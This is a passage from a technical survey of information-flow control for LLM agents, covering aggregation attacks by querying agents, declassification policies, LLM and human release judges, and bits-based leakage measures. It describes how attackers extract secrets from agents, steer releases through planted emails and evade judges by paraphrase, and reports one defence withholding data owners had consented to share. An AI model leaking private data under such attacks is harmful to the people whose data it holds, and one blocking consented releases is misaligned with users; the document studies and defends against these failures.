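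Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025), in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, tested whether agents can make such judgements themselves. Each agent held a table that was harmless alone. In one example, the first table linked customer numbers to names, the second linked those numbers to purchases, and the third contained insurance claims. Together, the tables revealed that a man with no diagnosed heart condition was buying heart-monitoring equipment. The test used 119 scenarios, with sensitive and harmless versions of the questions, and an attacking agent queried the other agents one at a time.

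The researchers gave the attacker a correct plan, so it didn't have to discover which facts to combine. They compared several defences:

- The agent reasons step by step about its own data before answering.
- It also receives a list of sensitive combinations and its own history of earlier questions.
- In the "theory-of-mind" defence, it additionally estimates what the questioner already knows and could infer from the answer.
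- In "self-voting", it has the list and the history, judges each question several times, and refuses if any of the judgements is a refusal.
- In CoDef, the agents pool their histories of questions and answers and vote, and one vote against is enough to refuse.

Each cell of the table gives the share of sensitive questions where the attacker failed, followed by the share of harmless questions that succeeded.

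| Defence | Qwen3-32B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | 31% / 69% | 34% / 66% | 71% / 64% |
| With list and own history | 30% / 64% | 39% / 74% | 92% / 64% |
| Theory of mind | 89% / 57% | 97% / 53% | 94% / 62% |
| Self-voting | 97% / 57% | 93% / 61% | 81% / 66% |
| CoDef | 87% / 70% | 90% / 70% | 88% / 66% |

The two weaker models made little use of the list of sensitive combinations and the history of the questioner's earlier questions until they had to vote or consider the questioner's aims. For GPT-5, the list and history alone worked about as well as the more elaborate methods. Newer models may therefore need less scaffolding, but they still need the list and the history.

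Patil and colleagues conclude that CoDef strikes the best balance, but their results clearly support this only for Gemini. On a stricter measure, which requires the defence to block a sensitive question and answer its harmless counterpart, self-voting did better than CoDef on Qwen, and theory of mind did better on GPT-5. The best score on that measure was 61.8% of pairs, for CoDef on Gemini.

Some of the blocking may not be due to the defences. The experiment counts a sensitive question as blocked whenever the attacker fails to infer the secret, even if the attacker's own mistake caused the failure. Roughly a third of harmless questions failed even with step-by-step reasoning alone, which suggests that the attacking model, Qwen3-32B, often made such mistakes. A more capable attacker with the same plan could probably extract more.

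SafeFlow combines this kind of judgement with labels. Its extended list of taints includes "aggregation risk", which marks facts that are individually permitted but together reveal something about a person. Code then blocks the combination from leaving without explicit permission. With this and two other new taints, the success rate of attacks fell from 12.7% to 10.4%, but the researchers did not measure how much the aggregation taint contributed.

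CoDef's pooled history would need labels too. It contains what each person asked and what the agents answered, so in the running example Marco's agent could see a private exchange between Priya and Alex's agent.

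## Conditions for releasing private data

Non-interference forbids Alex's agent from canceling the team lunch because of poor sales, even if every label is correct. It also forbids ordinary software. A login page that rejects a wrong guess reveals something about the password, and an average salary depends on every salary in it. *Declassification*, Sabelfeld and Sands's survey of how researchers define safe release, uses both examples to show that some systems would be useless if they never leaked a secret. Workplace agents have the same problem, since people want them to arrange meetings around private appointments and report results drawn from private files.

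A declassification rule permits one release of private data, and non-interference still applies to everything else. The difficulty is making sure that nobody can use the rule to extract more than its author intended. Endorsement, which treats untrusted data as trusted for a stated purpose, raises the same difficulty for integrity.

### Four questions about a release

Sabelfeld and Sands sort release policies by what they release, who controls the release, where in the system it happens and when. For the lunch notice, the answers might be:

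| Question | Rule for the lunch notice | What could happen without the rule |
|---|---|---|
| What? | Only whether the lunch is on | The notice mentions a 12% shortfall |
| Who? | Priya, who owns the figures | Marco persuades the agent to tell him |
| Where? | Only the lunch service may post it | Another tool posts the same fact unchecked |
| When? | After Priya has briefed the managers | Marco hears about the shortfall before they do |

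A policy that restricts one aspect of a release, such as how much data is revealed, can still fail if it leaves another open, such as who chooses the data. In an example from Sabelfeld and Sands, a shop may reveal up to four digits of a credit card number with each purchase, but the policy doesn't specify who picks the digits. An attacker who requests four different digits each time learns all sixteen after four purchases.

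### Limiting what a release reveals

Delimited release, which Sabelfeld and Myers introduced, restricts *what* a program may release. The policy is a list E of expressions whose values may become public. As before, s ~ s′ means that Marco can't tell two starting points apart. A program satisfies delimited release when

s ~ s′ and e(s) = e(s′) for every e in E ⟹ run(s) ~ run(s′).

If E is empty, this is ordinary non-interference.

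For the lunch notice, E contains only the expression `sales < target`. Suppose the target is 100. Sales of 80 and 90 both miss it, so the channel must look the same in both cases. A program that posts the cancellation passes. If it then lowers the target to 85 and posts a second notice, it fails, because that notice would differ between 80 and 90. The definition uses the values of the expressions at the start of the run, so a program can't find the exact sales figure by repeatedly changing the target.

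The definition doesn't account for how hard it is to reverse a released value. Suppose the policy releases a hash of the sales figure (a scrambled code computed from it), and no two figures have the same hash. Any two initial states with equal hashes then have equal sales figures, so a program that posts the figure itself also satisfies the definition.

Delimited release also covers only one run at a time. If Marco can have the program run again with a different target, each run satisfies delimited release, but he can combine the answers. Leakage measures address how much he learns from each answer, while conditions on who controls the release address whether he should be able to choose the target at all.

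### Keeping an attacker from steering a release

Robust declassification requires that an active attacker, who can change something in the system, learns no more than a passive one, who only watches. Write run₀ for a run without interference and runₐ for a run in which the attacker makes some change a, such as planting an email. For any s ~ s′, the requirement is

run₀(s) ~ run₀(s′) ⟹ runₐ(s) ~ runₐ(s′) for every a.

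If Alex sets the target to 100, Marco sees the same cancellation whether sales were 80 or 90. If Marco can plant an email that makes the agent use a target of 85 instead, he can tell 80 from 90, so the release isn't robust.

Robustness doesn't limit how much data is released. As Sabelfeld and Sands point out, any leak counts as intended under this condition unless an attacker can affect it. An agent that posts Priya's whole preview every Friday is robust if nobody else can influence what it posts or when.

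Microsoft describes its example policy for posting to a Teams channel as robust declassification. The policy decides as follows:

| Agent's context | Members who may not read the message | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted | Any number | Allow |
| Untrusted | None | Allow |
| Untrusted | At least one | Ask the user |

An instruction hidden in Marco's email can make the policy ask Alex for permission, but it can't answer for him.

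The policy's last rule blocks the post, but the rule before it prompts the user no matter how many members are unauthorised. So once the lookup has succeeded, the policy never blocks a post outright, and Alex can release Priya's figures without consulting her. Under Myers and Liskov's ownership labels, Priya would have to approve the release of her preview, and Marco the release of his email. This suits a shared workplace better, because the person running an agent often doesn't own the data it has read.

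### Sending data through a named gate

Intransitive non-interference restricts *where* a release happens. In Denning's order of labels, if data may flow from A to B and from B to C, it may also flow directly from A to C. Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, gives the example of an encryption device that needs a different rule. Message bodies must pass through the encryption unit, while headers, which network switches have to read, go through a bypass. Nothing else may pass from the private side to the network.

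The 1982 definition of non-interference replays a history without the secret holders' commands. Rushby, building on work by Haigh and Young, keeps a secret holder's command in the replay if later commands could have carried its effects to the observer along permitted routes. Write keep(w, u) for the commands that remain from history w for observer u. The system is secure when

out(w, u) = out(keep(w, u), u).

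Suppose Priya may influence a release service and the service may influence Marco, but Priya may not influence Marco directly.

| Commands before Marco looks at the channel | Priya's email in the replay | What Marco may see |
|---|---|---|
| Priya emails the preview | Deleted | Nothing that depends on the email |
| Priya emails the preview, then the service runs | Kept | Something that depends on the email |
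| The service runs, then Priya emails the preview | Deleted | Nothing that depends on the email |

The second row shows that once the service has run, the definition no longer protects anything Priya sent before then, so a service that posts her entire preview satisfies the definition. Rushby treats the gate's own behaviour as a separate problem.

One solution is to restrict the gate to a few kinds of output. In *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026), a model may propose a value, but trusted code must put it in a standard form, check it against trusted data and issue it for one named destination field. A time interval or an item from a short list qualifies, but a free-text explanation doesn't. The paper calls this declassification, but it is closer to endorsement because it deals with text an attacker may have written. The same restriction works for confidentiality. For example,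 the lunch service could accept only "on" or "cancelled" from the model and write the notice itself.

### Relaxing one part of a label

LLMbda, the programming language for agents, has an explicit `endorse` command. It splits each label into an integrity part and a confidentiality part. If the programmer gives a target label (i₁, c₁) for a value labelled (i₂, c₂), the result is

(i₁, c₂),

joined with the label of any choice that led to this step. The command ignores the target's confidentiality part.

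Garby and colleagues describe an agent that sorts incoming email and puts a tag in the subject line of its reply. Suppose a quarantined model tags Priya's email "sales". The tag is untrusted and readable only by Alex and Priya. The program checks that the tag is on a fixed list, then endorses it with the target "trusted, everyone". The result is trusted but still readable only by Alex and Priya, so the agent can use it in a reply to Priya but not in one to Marco. Text hidden in the email could make the model choose the wrong tag, but it couldn't add a new one.

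LLMbda's non-interference guarantee provably still holds for every observer who ignores integrity, whatever a program endorses and whatever untrusted input an attacker supplies. Endorsing data therefore can't release a secret. The proof works for any split of the labels into two independent parts, so swapping the parts gives a declassification command with the opposite guarantee. Using that command to release Priya's figures couldn't make untrusted text count as trusted.

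The guarantee depends on how the designer splits the label. If the whole label is in the part that programs may relax, the theorem still holds but protects nothing. The theorem also does not show that any particular endorsement is wise. In Garby and colleagues' banking tests, both successful attacks went through a file that the agent had endorsed.

An explicit command makes relaxations of a policy easier to find. FIDES has an option to let short answers, such as yes or no, past a policy, which Costa and colleagues left off in their experiments. Garby and colleagues object that when such an answer gets through, nobody can tell from the run whether it was an intended release or a leak. With their `endorse` command, a reviewer can search the program for every relaxation. But their agent writes its own programs, including the endorsements, so somebody would have to review new code for each task,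 although the agent does write that code before it reads any outside data.

### One approval for one message

Zhang's Agent libOS lets a person approve a single message without relabelling the original data. If Alex approves one sentence from Priya's preview for Marco, the system ties the approval to the content, its sources, the operation, a deadline and the agent process, so no other agent can use it.

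Alex can't approve sending data more sensitive than the operator's limit for Marco's address, and his approval doesn't make untrusted data trusted. If the system crashes when the message may already have gone out, the runtime treats the approval as used and doesn't resend the message automatically. Permanently lowering a label requires a separate administrative right, which the agent can't request through its ordinary memory tools.

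Zhang doesn't claim to control what a recipient does with a message after delivery. *MNC* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by attaching conditions to the released data. A contract specifies the purpose, the recipient, the permitted fields, how long the data may be used, where it may go next and whether an agent may save it.

Suppose Alex's agent is arranging a meeting and Priya is busy until three because of a confidential board call. The procedure is:

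1. The application prepares several possible answers, such as the full reason, a redacted summary or "three o'clock".
2. Code removes answers that break the contract or don't contain enough information to arrange the meeting.
3. It chooses the remaining answer with the lowest estimated risk, here "three o'clock".
4. A monitor applies the contract whenever an agent forwards, logs, saves or retrieves the answer. Anything derived from the answer may have stricter conditions but not looser ones.

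Xu and colleagues compared MNC with a system that released the same text without conditions. Both delivered the text to the authorised recipient, but only MNC blocked forwarding, logging, long-term storage and retrieval after the deadline. So even a well-chosen text can end up in the wrong place if nothing controls its later use. However, the monitor has to cover every channel involved, and "lowest risk" means the lowest among the answers the application's developers thought of.

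### A language model as the release judge

Fixed forms work for a lunch notice or a meeting time, but not for a reply to Marco in ordinary prose, so FlowSeal has a separate language model judge such text. Shim and colleagues give the judge two inputs: the full text of the relevant private records and the agent's proposed output. The judge must return only SAFE or BLOCKED, because an explanation could reveal private data. SAFE means nothing in the output can be derived from the records. The judge doesn't receive the conversation, which contains Marco's reasons for wanting the figures.

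The security guarantee now depends on a fallible model. Under Shim and colleagues' confidentiality theorem, private data can reach an unauthorised recipient only if the judge wrongly answers SAFE. Shim and colleagues argue that choosing between two answers from two fixed inputs is easier than open-ended reasoning about privacy. An attacker also can't alter the labels or stop the code from calling the judge. Measured leakage was low, at 0% to 3.3% of private items across eight attacks. The highest figure came from conversations adapted from ConVerse, a benchmark in which one agent tries to extract information from another.

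But those figures understate how often the judge makes mistakes, because the agents were also told to protect privacy and didn't always try to send private data. When Shim and colleagues removed these instructions but kept the judge, leakage in the shared-document attack rose from 0.5% to 8.8%. They describe the instructions as not critical to security, but this result suggests that the instructions prevent much of the leakage.

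The judge's main weakness was paraphrase, including private values embedded in longer sentences. The researchers also suggest that an attacker could split one fact across several messages that each look harmless, but they did not test this. An attacker may also be able to influence the output that the judge reads, but the study did not cover prompt injection, so the results don't show whether planted text could make the judge answer SAFE.

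FlowSeal also withheld data it should have released. In a separate test where the data's owner was willing to consent, agents with FlowSeal delivered 32.7% of the requested items, compared with 61.0% to 85.6% for four other defences. This was partly because they asked for consent less often, 0.71 times per run compared with 0.92 to 1.01 for the other defences.

The reply to the objection is only partly convincing. Keeping the judge away from the conversation removes one way to manipulate it, but its error rate could be higher on new attacks than on the known attacks used to measure it. Zhang gives an optional classifier less power. It can stop an automatic approval or send a request to a person, but it can't permit a release that the fixed rules forbid. Those rules still apply if it misclassifies a private message as harmless. The drawback is that people have to make more of the decisions.

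### A person as the release judge

A person asked to approve a release may know things that no label records, such as that Priya has already told Marco the figures in person. But people who see too many approval requests stop reading them. Microsoft warns that asking about every consequential action makes people less vigilant. Kolluri and colleagues cite studies of this fatigue from 2011 and 2016, which predate today's agents. The more recent evidence is anecdotal, including Robb's "always allow" permissions and Invariant Labs' observation that many users choose the same setting.

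The counterargument is that labels can remove most of the unnecessary requests. Kolluri and colleagues counted the approvals that agents using o3-mini needed across the AgentDojo tasks they completed:

| Agent | Approvals needed |
|---|---|
| No labels, asks before every consequential action | 48.2 |
| Labels only | 32.4 |
| FIDES | 18.8 |

The three agents completed similar shares of the tasks. Prudentia, which also plans around the policies, needed about a third as many approvals as the agent without labels. In a second benchmark, where agents commented and voted on simulated GitLab and Reddit pages, Prudentia needed no approvals, while the agent without labels needed between 1 and 3.7 per task on average. Those tasks never required the planning model to read what other users had written.

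These are counts of requests, and nobody measured whether people judge the remaining requests more carefully. Some of the reduction comes from letting agents send data without asking when their context is trusted, so an employer that also wants to catch honest mistakes should expect more requests than the table shows.

Labels can also make each request more informative. Instead of "Allow send_email?", the platform could show Alex "This reply draws on Priya's sales preview, which Marco may not read. Send it?" The platform should write this from the labels, because an attacker may have influenced the agent's own description of the message. Microsoft's example policy uses the labels but identifies unauthorised readers by user ID, a string of 32 letters and digits that few people would recognise.

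## Measuring leakage in bits

Suppose Priya lets Alex's agent answer Marco's yes/no questions about her quarterly sales. Marco learns little from one answer, but he can work out the six-digit figure from twenty well-chosen questions. Non-interference would forbid even the first answer. Quantitative information flow instead measures how much each answer reveals, so a platform can allow small leaks and track the total.

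### The best guess before and after

The calculation starts with a prior π, which gives the probability of each possible secret before the observer sees anything. A channel matrix C then gives the probability C(x, y) of output y when the secret is x. Suppose Marco asks whether he should worry, and the agent's two possible replies have these probabilities:

| Sales | "Please ask Priya" | "Nothing to worry about" |
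|---|---|---|
| Down | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Flat | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Up | 0.1 | 0.9 |

If Marco had to guess the result before asking, he would pick the most probable one. Smith (2009), in *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow*, calls his chance of being right the vulnerability of the secret:

V(X) = maxₓ π(x).

After the reply, Marco picks whichever result is now most probable. His chance of being right, averaged over the possible replies, is

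V(X|Y) = Σ_y maxₓ π(x) C(x, y).

The min-entropy leakage is log₂(V(X|Y) / V(X)), so one bit of leakage means that his chance has doubled.

If Marco considers the three results equally likely, his chance of guessing correctly rises from 0.33 to (0.9 + 0.9)/3 = 0.6, a leakage of 0.85 bits. If he instead gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, it rises only from 0.6 to 0.54 + 0.15 = 0.69, a leakage of 0.20 bits. The leakage depends on what Marco already believes, which the platform rarely knows.

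Capacity avoids this problem, because it is the largest leakage for any prior. *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (2019) credits Braun, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi with a simple formula for it:

capacity = log₂ Σ_y maxₓ C(x, y).

One takes the largest entry in each column, adds them up and takes the logarithm. In the example this gives log₂(0.9 + 0.9) = 0.85 bits. The formula holds because π(x) is never larger than V(X), and so

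V(X|Y) ≤ V(X) · Σ_y maxₓ C(x, y).

When all secrets are equally likely, the two sides are equal.

No entry in the matrix exceeds 1, so the capacity is at most log₂ of the number of possible outputs. This is the most useful bound for agents because a platform can restrict which answers it lets through and count the possible ones, even though nobody can write out the full matrix for a language model.

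### Guessing a PIN

Suppose Alex's agent holds the four-digit PIN of the office safe, and all 10,000 PINs are equally likely. A yes/no answer has two possible values, so it leaks at most one bit and raises Marco's chance of guessing the PIN on the first try from 1 in 10,000 to at most 2 in 10,000. Ten answers raise it to at most 1,024 in 10,000. Fourteen answers can distinguish 16,384 values, which is enough to determine the PIN.

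How close Marco gets to these limits depends on his questions. The table shows his chance of guessing the PIN in one try, out of 10,000:

| Answers | "Is it exactly this number?" | "Is it at least this number?" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 11 | 1,024 |
| 13 | 14 | 8,192 |
| 14 | 15 | 10,000 |

The first answer leaks one bit in both columns. But a "no" to "Is it exactly 1234?" leaves 9,999 possibilities, while a good "at least" question always removes about half of them. Smith points out that k answers can separate the secrets into only k + 1 groups with "exactly" questions but 2ᵏ with "at least" questions. He was concerned that a measure gives the same leakage to two tests that behave so differently when repeated.

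Adding up the capacities of the individual answers never understates the total leak, though it can greatly overstate it. This is why a login page can safely allow several wrong guesses, while an agent that compares a secret with any number Marco chooses can safely answer only a few questions.

Repeating a question also helps Marco if the agent's replies are partly random. Suppose sales are equally likely to be down or up, and the agent replies as in the first table. With one reply, he guesses correctly 90% of the time. If he asks in separate conversations and goes with the majority answer, he is right 97.2% of the time with three replies and 99.1% with five. Random answers give lasting protection only if the platform limits how often he can ask. The limit has to cover every agent that holds the secret and any colleague who might ask on his behalf.

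### Why mutual information can mislead

Most of the earlier research that Smith reviewed used Shannon's measures instead. The entropy H(X) = Σ π(x) log₂(1/π(x)) describes the average uncertainty about a secret, and the mutual information

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

is the average amount by which the output reduces it. Smith constructed two programs to show that this number can be a poor guide to the risk of a correct guess. In a version for agents, the secret is a random 64-bit access token:

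```
def rare(token):
    if token % 8 == 0: return token
    return 1

def partial(token):
    return token % 512
```

The program `rare` reveals the whole token one time in eight and almost nothing otherwise. The program `partial` always reveals the last nine bits.

| | `rare` | `partial` |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 8.17 bits | 9 bits |
| Chance of guessing the token | About 1 in 8 | 1 in 2⁵⁵ |
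| Min-entropy leakage | About 61 bits | 9 bits |

An attacker has a one-in-eight chance of getting the complete token from `rare` and no realistic chance of guessing it from `partial`. Yet `rare` looks slightly safer by mutual information, because that measure averages one disastrous run with seven harmless ones.

Min-entropy leakage is also incomplete, because no single number describes the threat from both an attacker with several guesses and one who must not guess wrong. Smith compares `rare` with a program that always reveals all but the last three bits of the token. Both leak about 61 bits. An attacker with eight tries would prefer the second program, because one of the eight remaining tokens must be right. If a wrong guess sets off an alarm, the attacker would prefer `rare`, because its output shows whether it has revealed the whole token.

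### Partial and approximate guesses

Marco may not need the exact sales figure. A gain function g(w, x) gives the value to him of taking action w when the secret is x. His expected gain before and after seeing the output is

V_g(π) = max_w Σₓ π(x) g(w, x)

V_g(π, C) = Σ_y max_w Σₓ π(x) C(x, y) g(w, x).

If g is 1 for a correct guess and 0 otherwise, these equal V(X) and V(X|Y). Other choices of g can describe an attacker who gets several tries, wants only part of a secret or is satisfied with an approximate answer.

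Suppose sales changed by a whole number of percent between −50 and +49, with all 100 values equally likely, and Marco gains 1 if his guess is within five points of the true figure. A well-placed guess covers 11 values, so his chance is 11%. If he learns whether sales fell, 50 values remain and his chance doubles to 22%. His chance of guessing the exact figure also doubles, from 1% to 2%.

The doubling reflects a general bound. For any prior and any non-negative gain function, no output can multiply an attacker's expected gain by more than 2 to the power of the capacity. Gonze, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) call this the "Miracle Theorem" in *Beyond Epsilon*, and *Compositional security and collateral leakage* (2016) describes the resulting measure as the most robust estimate of leakage. A platform can therefore limit leakage without knowing what Marco believes or wants.

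The bound also covers facts related to the secret. If the sales figures make redundancies more or less likely, an agent's one-bit answer about sales can at most double Marco's chance of guessing correctly whether redundancies are coming.

A limit on leakage in bits is useful only when compared with the size of the secret. A one-bit answer can double an attacker's chance of guessing the secret, which is harmless if the chance was one in a million, but not if it was one in two. For example, whether sales missed the target is a yes/no secret, so a one-bit answer can reveal it completely.

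### Answers with a fixed form

Counting the possible outputs works well for short, fixed forms and badly for prose:

| Form of the answer | Possible values | Capacity at most |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 bit |
| Half-hour slot in an eight-hour day | 16 | 4 bits |
| Four-digit number | 10,000 | 13.3 bits |
| 500 letters and spaces | 27⁵⁰⁰ | 2,377 bits |

Most strings of 500 letters are gibberish, so the last figure is too high for real text. But even at one bit per character, a rough estimate for ordinary English, the paragraph could carry 500 bits. That is 25 times the 20 bits needed to reveal Priya's six-digit figure, so the bound gives no protection. The bound is also the same whether the paragraph reveals her figure or describes the weather.

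FIDES, Microsoft's agent design, builds this ranking into its labels. Costa and colleagues add a type to each label and order the types by how much information they can carry:

Boolean ⊑ item from a fixed list ⊑ free text.

When the planning model queries a quarantined model, it specifies the type of the answer. The software lets the quarantined model produce only tokens that fit that type, so an injected instruction can't turn a yes/no answer into a paragraph. A policy can accept a Boolean where it would reject free text. In Costa and colleagues' example, which concerns integrity, a yes/no answer from an untrusted email gives the attacker at most one bit of influence over the action that depends on it. Applied to confidentiality, the same rule could let a yes/no answer about Priya's report reach Marco.

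The types describe individual answers, not the total information released. The join of two Boolean types is still Boolean, so a context holding ten yes/no answers can have the same type as a context holding one, although it may contain ten bits. Repetition is also the weakness Garby and colleagues found in CaMeL's retry loop, and their objection that such small releases are hard to audit applies here too.

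A counter would solve the repetition problem. For each secret and each audience, the platform could add up the capacities of the answers it has released and stop answering when the total reaches a limit. The auditing problem needs a separate record of who authorised each kind of answer and why.

### A narrow channel between two agents

An agent that works for hours sends far more than a few yes/no answers. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Amazon for running agents with limited permissions, and suggests splitting such work between two agents. A private agent can read a project's source code but has no network access, while a public researcher can search a few indexes of papers but can't read the project. The private agent mails a question to the researcher, which searches and mails back a summary.

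Let S be the private source code and Z the public information available to both agents. M is all the mail from the private agent, and E is all the researcher's outgoing traffic. If S can affect E only through M, then

I(S; E | Z) ≤ I(S; M | Z) ≤ H(M | Z) ≤ 8k bits,

where k is the fixed total length of M in bytes. The first step is the data-processing inequality, by which later processing can't add information about a secret. The researcher can make thousands of web requests without weakening the bound.

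Eisenach and colleagues use mutual information, which can be an unreliable measure of how easily a secret can be guessed, as we saw with `rare`. Their conclusion also holds for min-entropy leakage here, because M has at most 2⁸ᵏ possible values.

The bound depends on several assumptions:

- The private agent pads its mail to a fixed length, since a varying length would carry information too.
- The timing and number of messages reveal nothing, or count as part of M.
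- The two agents share no files or other state that either of them can observe.
- The researcher has no other source of information about the private data.

L3M's permissions set up the split, but Eisenach and colleagues say the permissions don't prove that the assumptions hold. The current version also doesn't enforce a limit on the mail.

The bound is more useful for large secrets than for small ones. A 32-byte message can carry 256 bits, so limiting messages to that size protects nearly all of a million-byte code base but doesn't protect Priya's sales figure at all. Even a two-byte message could raise Marco's chance of guessing a random six-digit figure from one in a million to 65,536 in a million, or about 6.6%.

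A menu is even narrower. The public agent could offer reports on 16 competitors, and the private agent would reply with the number of the one it wants. This reply carries four bits, so the chance rises to at most 16 in a million. The public agent must be able to understand the menu without private data, because options written from private data would themselves leak information.

L3M also outlines a meter for agents that do more varied work. For each kind of private data, it would count the bytes that have entered an agent and the bytes the agent has sent since. The leak is at most the smaller total. If an agent reads 64 private bytes and then sends two 50-byte requests, it has leaked at most 64 bytes. The meter would count unclassified inputs as private, so a forgotten label would make the estimate too high rather than too low. The design has not been implemented, and like other size limits,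 it can't distinguish a leak from a harmless message. If an agent read Priya's preview and then sent one ordinary email, the meter would give the same figure whether or not the email contained any of the preview.

### Adding up leakage along a chain

Many systems pass work along a line of agents, each of which may add private data of its own. Asif and Amiri (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, study how much the final output reveals. Agent i receives the previous agent's output Oᵢ₋₁, some public input and its own secret Sᵢ, and it produces Oᵢ. Suppose each agent keeps within a budget,

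I(Oᵢ; Sᵢ) ≤ εᵢ.

They assume that the secrets are independent and that earlier secrets affect later outputs only through the messages passed along. Their theorem for N agents is

I(O_N; S₁, …, S_N) ≤ Σᵢ 2ᴺ⁻ⁱ εᵢ.

With five agents and a budget of one bit each, the limit is 16 + 8 + 4 + 2 + 1 = 31 bits. Asif and Amiri conclude that leakage can grow exponentially with the length of the chain, and that leaks by early agents matter most.

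The theorem is correct under its assumptions, but the exponential growth comes from a loose step in the proof, which counts the same earlier leakage repeatedly. Their own assumptions give a much better bound. Start by separating the last agent's secret from the others:

I(O_N; S₁, …, S_N) = I(O_N; S_N) + I(O_N; S₁, …, S_N₋₁ | S_N).

The first term is at most ε_N. For the second, once S_N is fixed, the earlier secrets can reach O_N only through O_N₋₁, which is itself independent of S_N. The second term is therefore at most I(O_N₋₁; S₁, …, S_N₋₁), the same quantity for a chain that is one agent shorter. Repeating the step gives

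I(O_N; S₁, …, S_N) ≤ ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_N.

Five agents with one bit each can leak at most five bits in total. Leakage adds up along the chain rather than doubling at every step, and every position counts equally.

The assumption about messages matters more than the choice between the two formulas. Suppose the first agent adds a random six-digit number to Priya's sales figure and passes on only the last six digits of the sum. This output alone reveals nothing about sales, so the agent stays within a budget of zero. But if the last agent can read the random number in a shared memory, it can subtract that number and print the sales figure, so the whole secret leaks even though every agent has kept to its budget. Asif and Amiri's assumptions exclude such shared information, but real agents often see the same user request or the same notes. A platform would have to account for what the agents share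 when it measures each agent's leakage, much as L3M's formula conditions on the public inputs Z.

Asif and Amiri also trained chains of two to five small open models to leak less. The training objective penalizes the estimated mutual information between each agent's output and its own secret. A second neural network estimates this by learning to distinguish real pairs of outputs and secrets from shuffled ones. The table gives the results for one LLaMA model on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. In each cell, the first number is for ordinary training and the second is for training with the penalty.

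| Agents | Average estimated leakage per agent | Attacker failed to infer the secret | Harmless questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.49 / 0.06 | 42% / 81% | 95% / 89% |
| 3 | 0.70 / 0.08 | 33% / 78% | 93% / 87% |
| 4 | 0.90 / 0.10 | 26% / 74% | 90% / 84% |
| 5 | 1.05 / 0.14 | 21% / 70% | 87% / 81% |

The penalty clearly reduced what this attacker could infer, but it also lowered correct answers by six points. Longer chains leaked more, even though the fourth agent's job was to remove sensitive information and the fifth checked the result for compliance.

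The increase from 0.49 to 1.05 doesn't support the theorem, although Asif and Amiri think it does. The column averages what each agent reveals about its own secret, while the theorem limits what the last output reveals about all the secrets together. The individual leakages are inputs to the theorem, which doesn't predict that they will rise. The secrets in the medical and financial tests were internal data, such as representations of private prompts and routing states, so the results also don't show how well the method would protect a colleague's email.

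### Proved limits and tested attackers

A count of possible outputs gives an upper limit on leakage that holds for every attacker. A test with a particular attacker gives a lower limit. If an attacker guesses correctly with probability a, the best possible attacker does at least as well, and so

log₂(a / V(X)) ≤ leakage ≤ log₂(number of outputs).

Suppose Priya's sales fall into one of 16 equally likely bands, and the agent may give Marco one of eight fixed replies. If a test attacker names the right band 25% of the time, compared with 6.25% by chance, the leakage is between two and three bits. If the attacker does no better than chance, the lower limit falls to zero, but the upper limit stays at three bits because a better attacker might succeed. With free text, the upper limit rises to the four bits needed to identify the band.

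Gonze and colleagues make the same criticism of research on privacy attacks, whose results remain tied to particular strategies. The criticism also applies to most of the leak rates measured for agents, including those for FlowSeal. The neural estimate in Asif and Amiri's experiments is similarly limited because it can capture only the relationships its network can represent, so a low value may mean that the network missed a relationship.

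A developer could estimate the channel matrix by running the agent many times with each possible secret. This works when the agent picks from eight fixed replies. With free text, almost every reply is unique, and a naive calculation would treat each one as proof of the secret that produced it. Sorting the replies into a few groups, such as "hopeful" and "gloomy", makes the calculation possible but ignores any information in the wording.

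Comparing the leakage of two designs can be easier than measuring the leakage of either. One channel refines another if its output can be computed from the other's output without using the secret. If one version of the agent tells Marco which of four bands sales fall into, and another merges these bands into "low" and "high", the second leaks no more than the first to any attacker with any prior. Gonze and colleagues compare methods for collecting randomised personal data this way and find that some methods previously considered optimal are strictly worse than others.

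### Leakage in a single run

All these measures average over the replies an agent might give, which is right for deciding whether to deploy it. A monitor that watches one conversation might instead measure what Marco has learned so far. Soares, Alvim and Fernandes (2025) show in *A new measure for dynamic leakage based on quantitative information flow* that the obvious way to calculate this can give the wrong result.

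In a version of one of their examples, Marco believes with probability 7/8 that sales are on target, and assigns probability 1/16 each to a small and a large shortfall. The agent then tells him that sales missed the target. His entropy rises from 0.67 bits to 1 bit, because a small and a large shortfall are now equally likely. A monitor that measures leakage as the drop in entropy would report −0.33 bits, although Marco has just learned the most important fact in the report.

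Soares and colleagues solve this by judging both of Marco's guesses against what is now known. His old guess, "on target", has no chance of being right. His new one has a 50% chance, so the measure shows a gain.

Averaging over both possible answers gives no better warning. Marco would guess right 7/8 of the time before asking and 15/16 of the time afterwards, a leakage of only 0.10 bits. The leakage is small because bad news was unlikely, which is little comfort to Priya in the quarter when the news is bad. The capacity of the yes/no answer is one bit in every quarter, so a budget based on capacity doesn't depend on the answer.

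## Sanitising text before it is shared

A sanitiser changes a text before it reaches a sink, so that an agent can share part of it instead of nothing. Suppose Alex's private notes contain this passage:

> Priya Shah, who runs sales in our Cardiff office, is away until 12 May after knee surgery. She won the city's marathon in 2024. Her number is 07700 900142.

Only Alex and Priya may read the original, but the team needs to know that sales will be short of staff. Alex's agent therefore needs a sanitised version to post in the channel, where Marco will see it. The table shows what four methods might produce.

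| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Remove names and identifiers | "[NAME], who runs sales in our [PLACE] office, is away until [DATE] after knee surgery. She won the city's marathon in [DATE]. Her number is [PHONE]." |
| Replace details with broader categories | "A manager in Wales is away until late spring after an operation. She is a successful runner." |
| Rewrite until a second model can't tell who it is | "A colleague is away for some weeks for personal reasons." |
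| Extract fixed fields | Department: sales. Away: yes. Back: May. |

The first version hides Priya's name, but anyone who knows who runs sales can still learn about her surgery. From the last version, Marco can tell that Priya is away but not why. In a small team, where people easily recognise one another, hiding the private fact usually works better than hiding the person's identity.

### What a proof would have to cover

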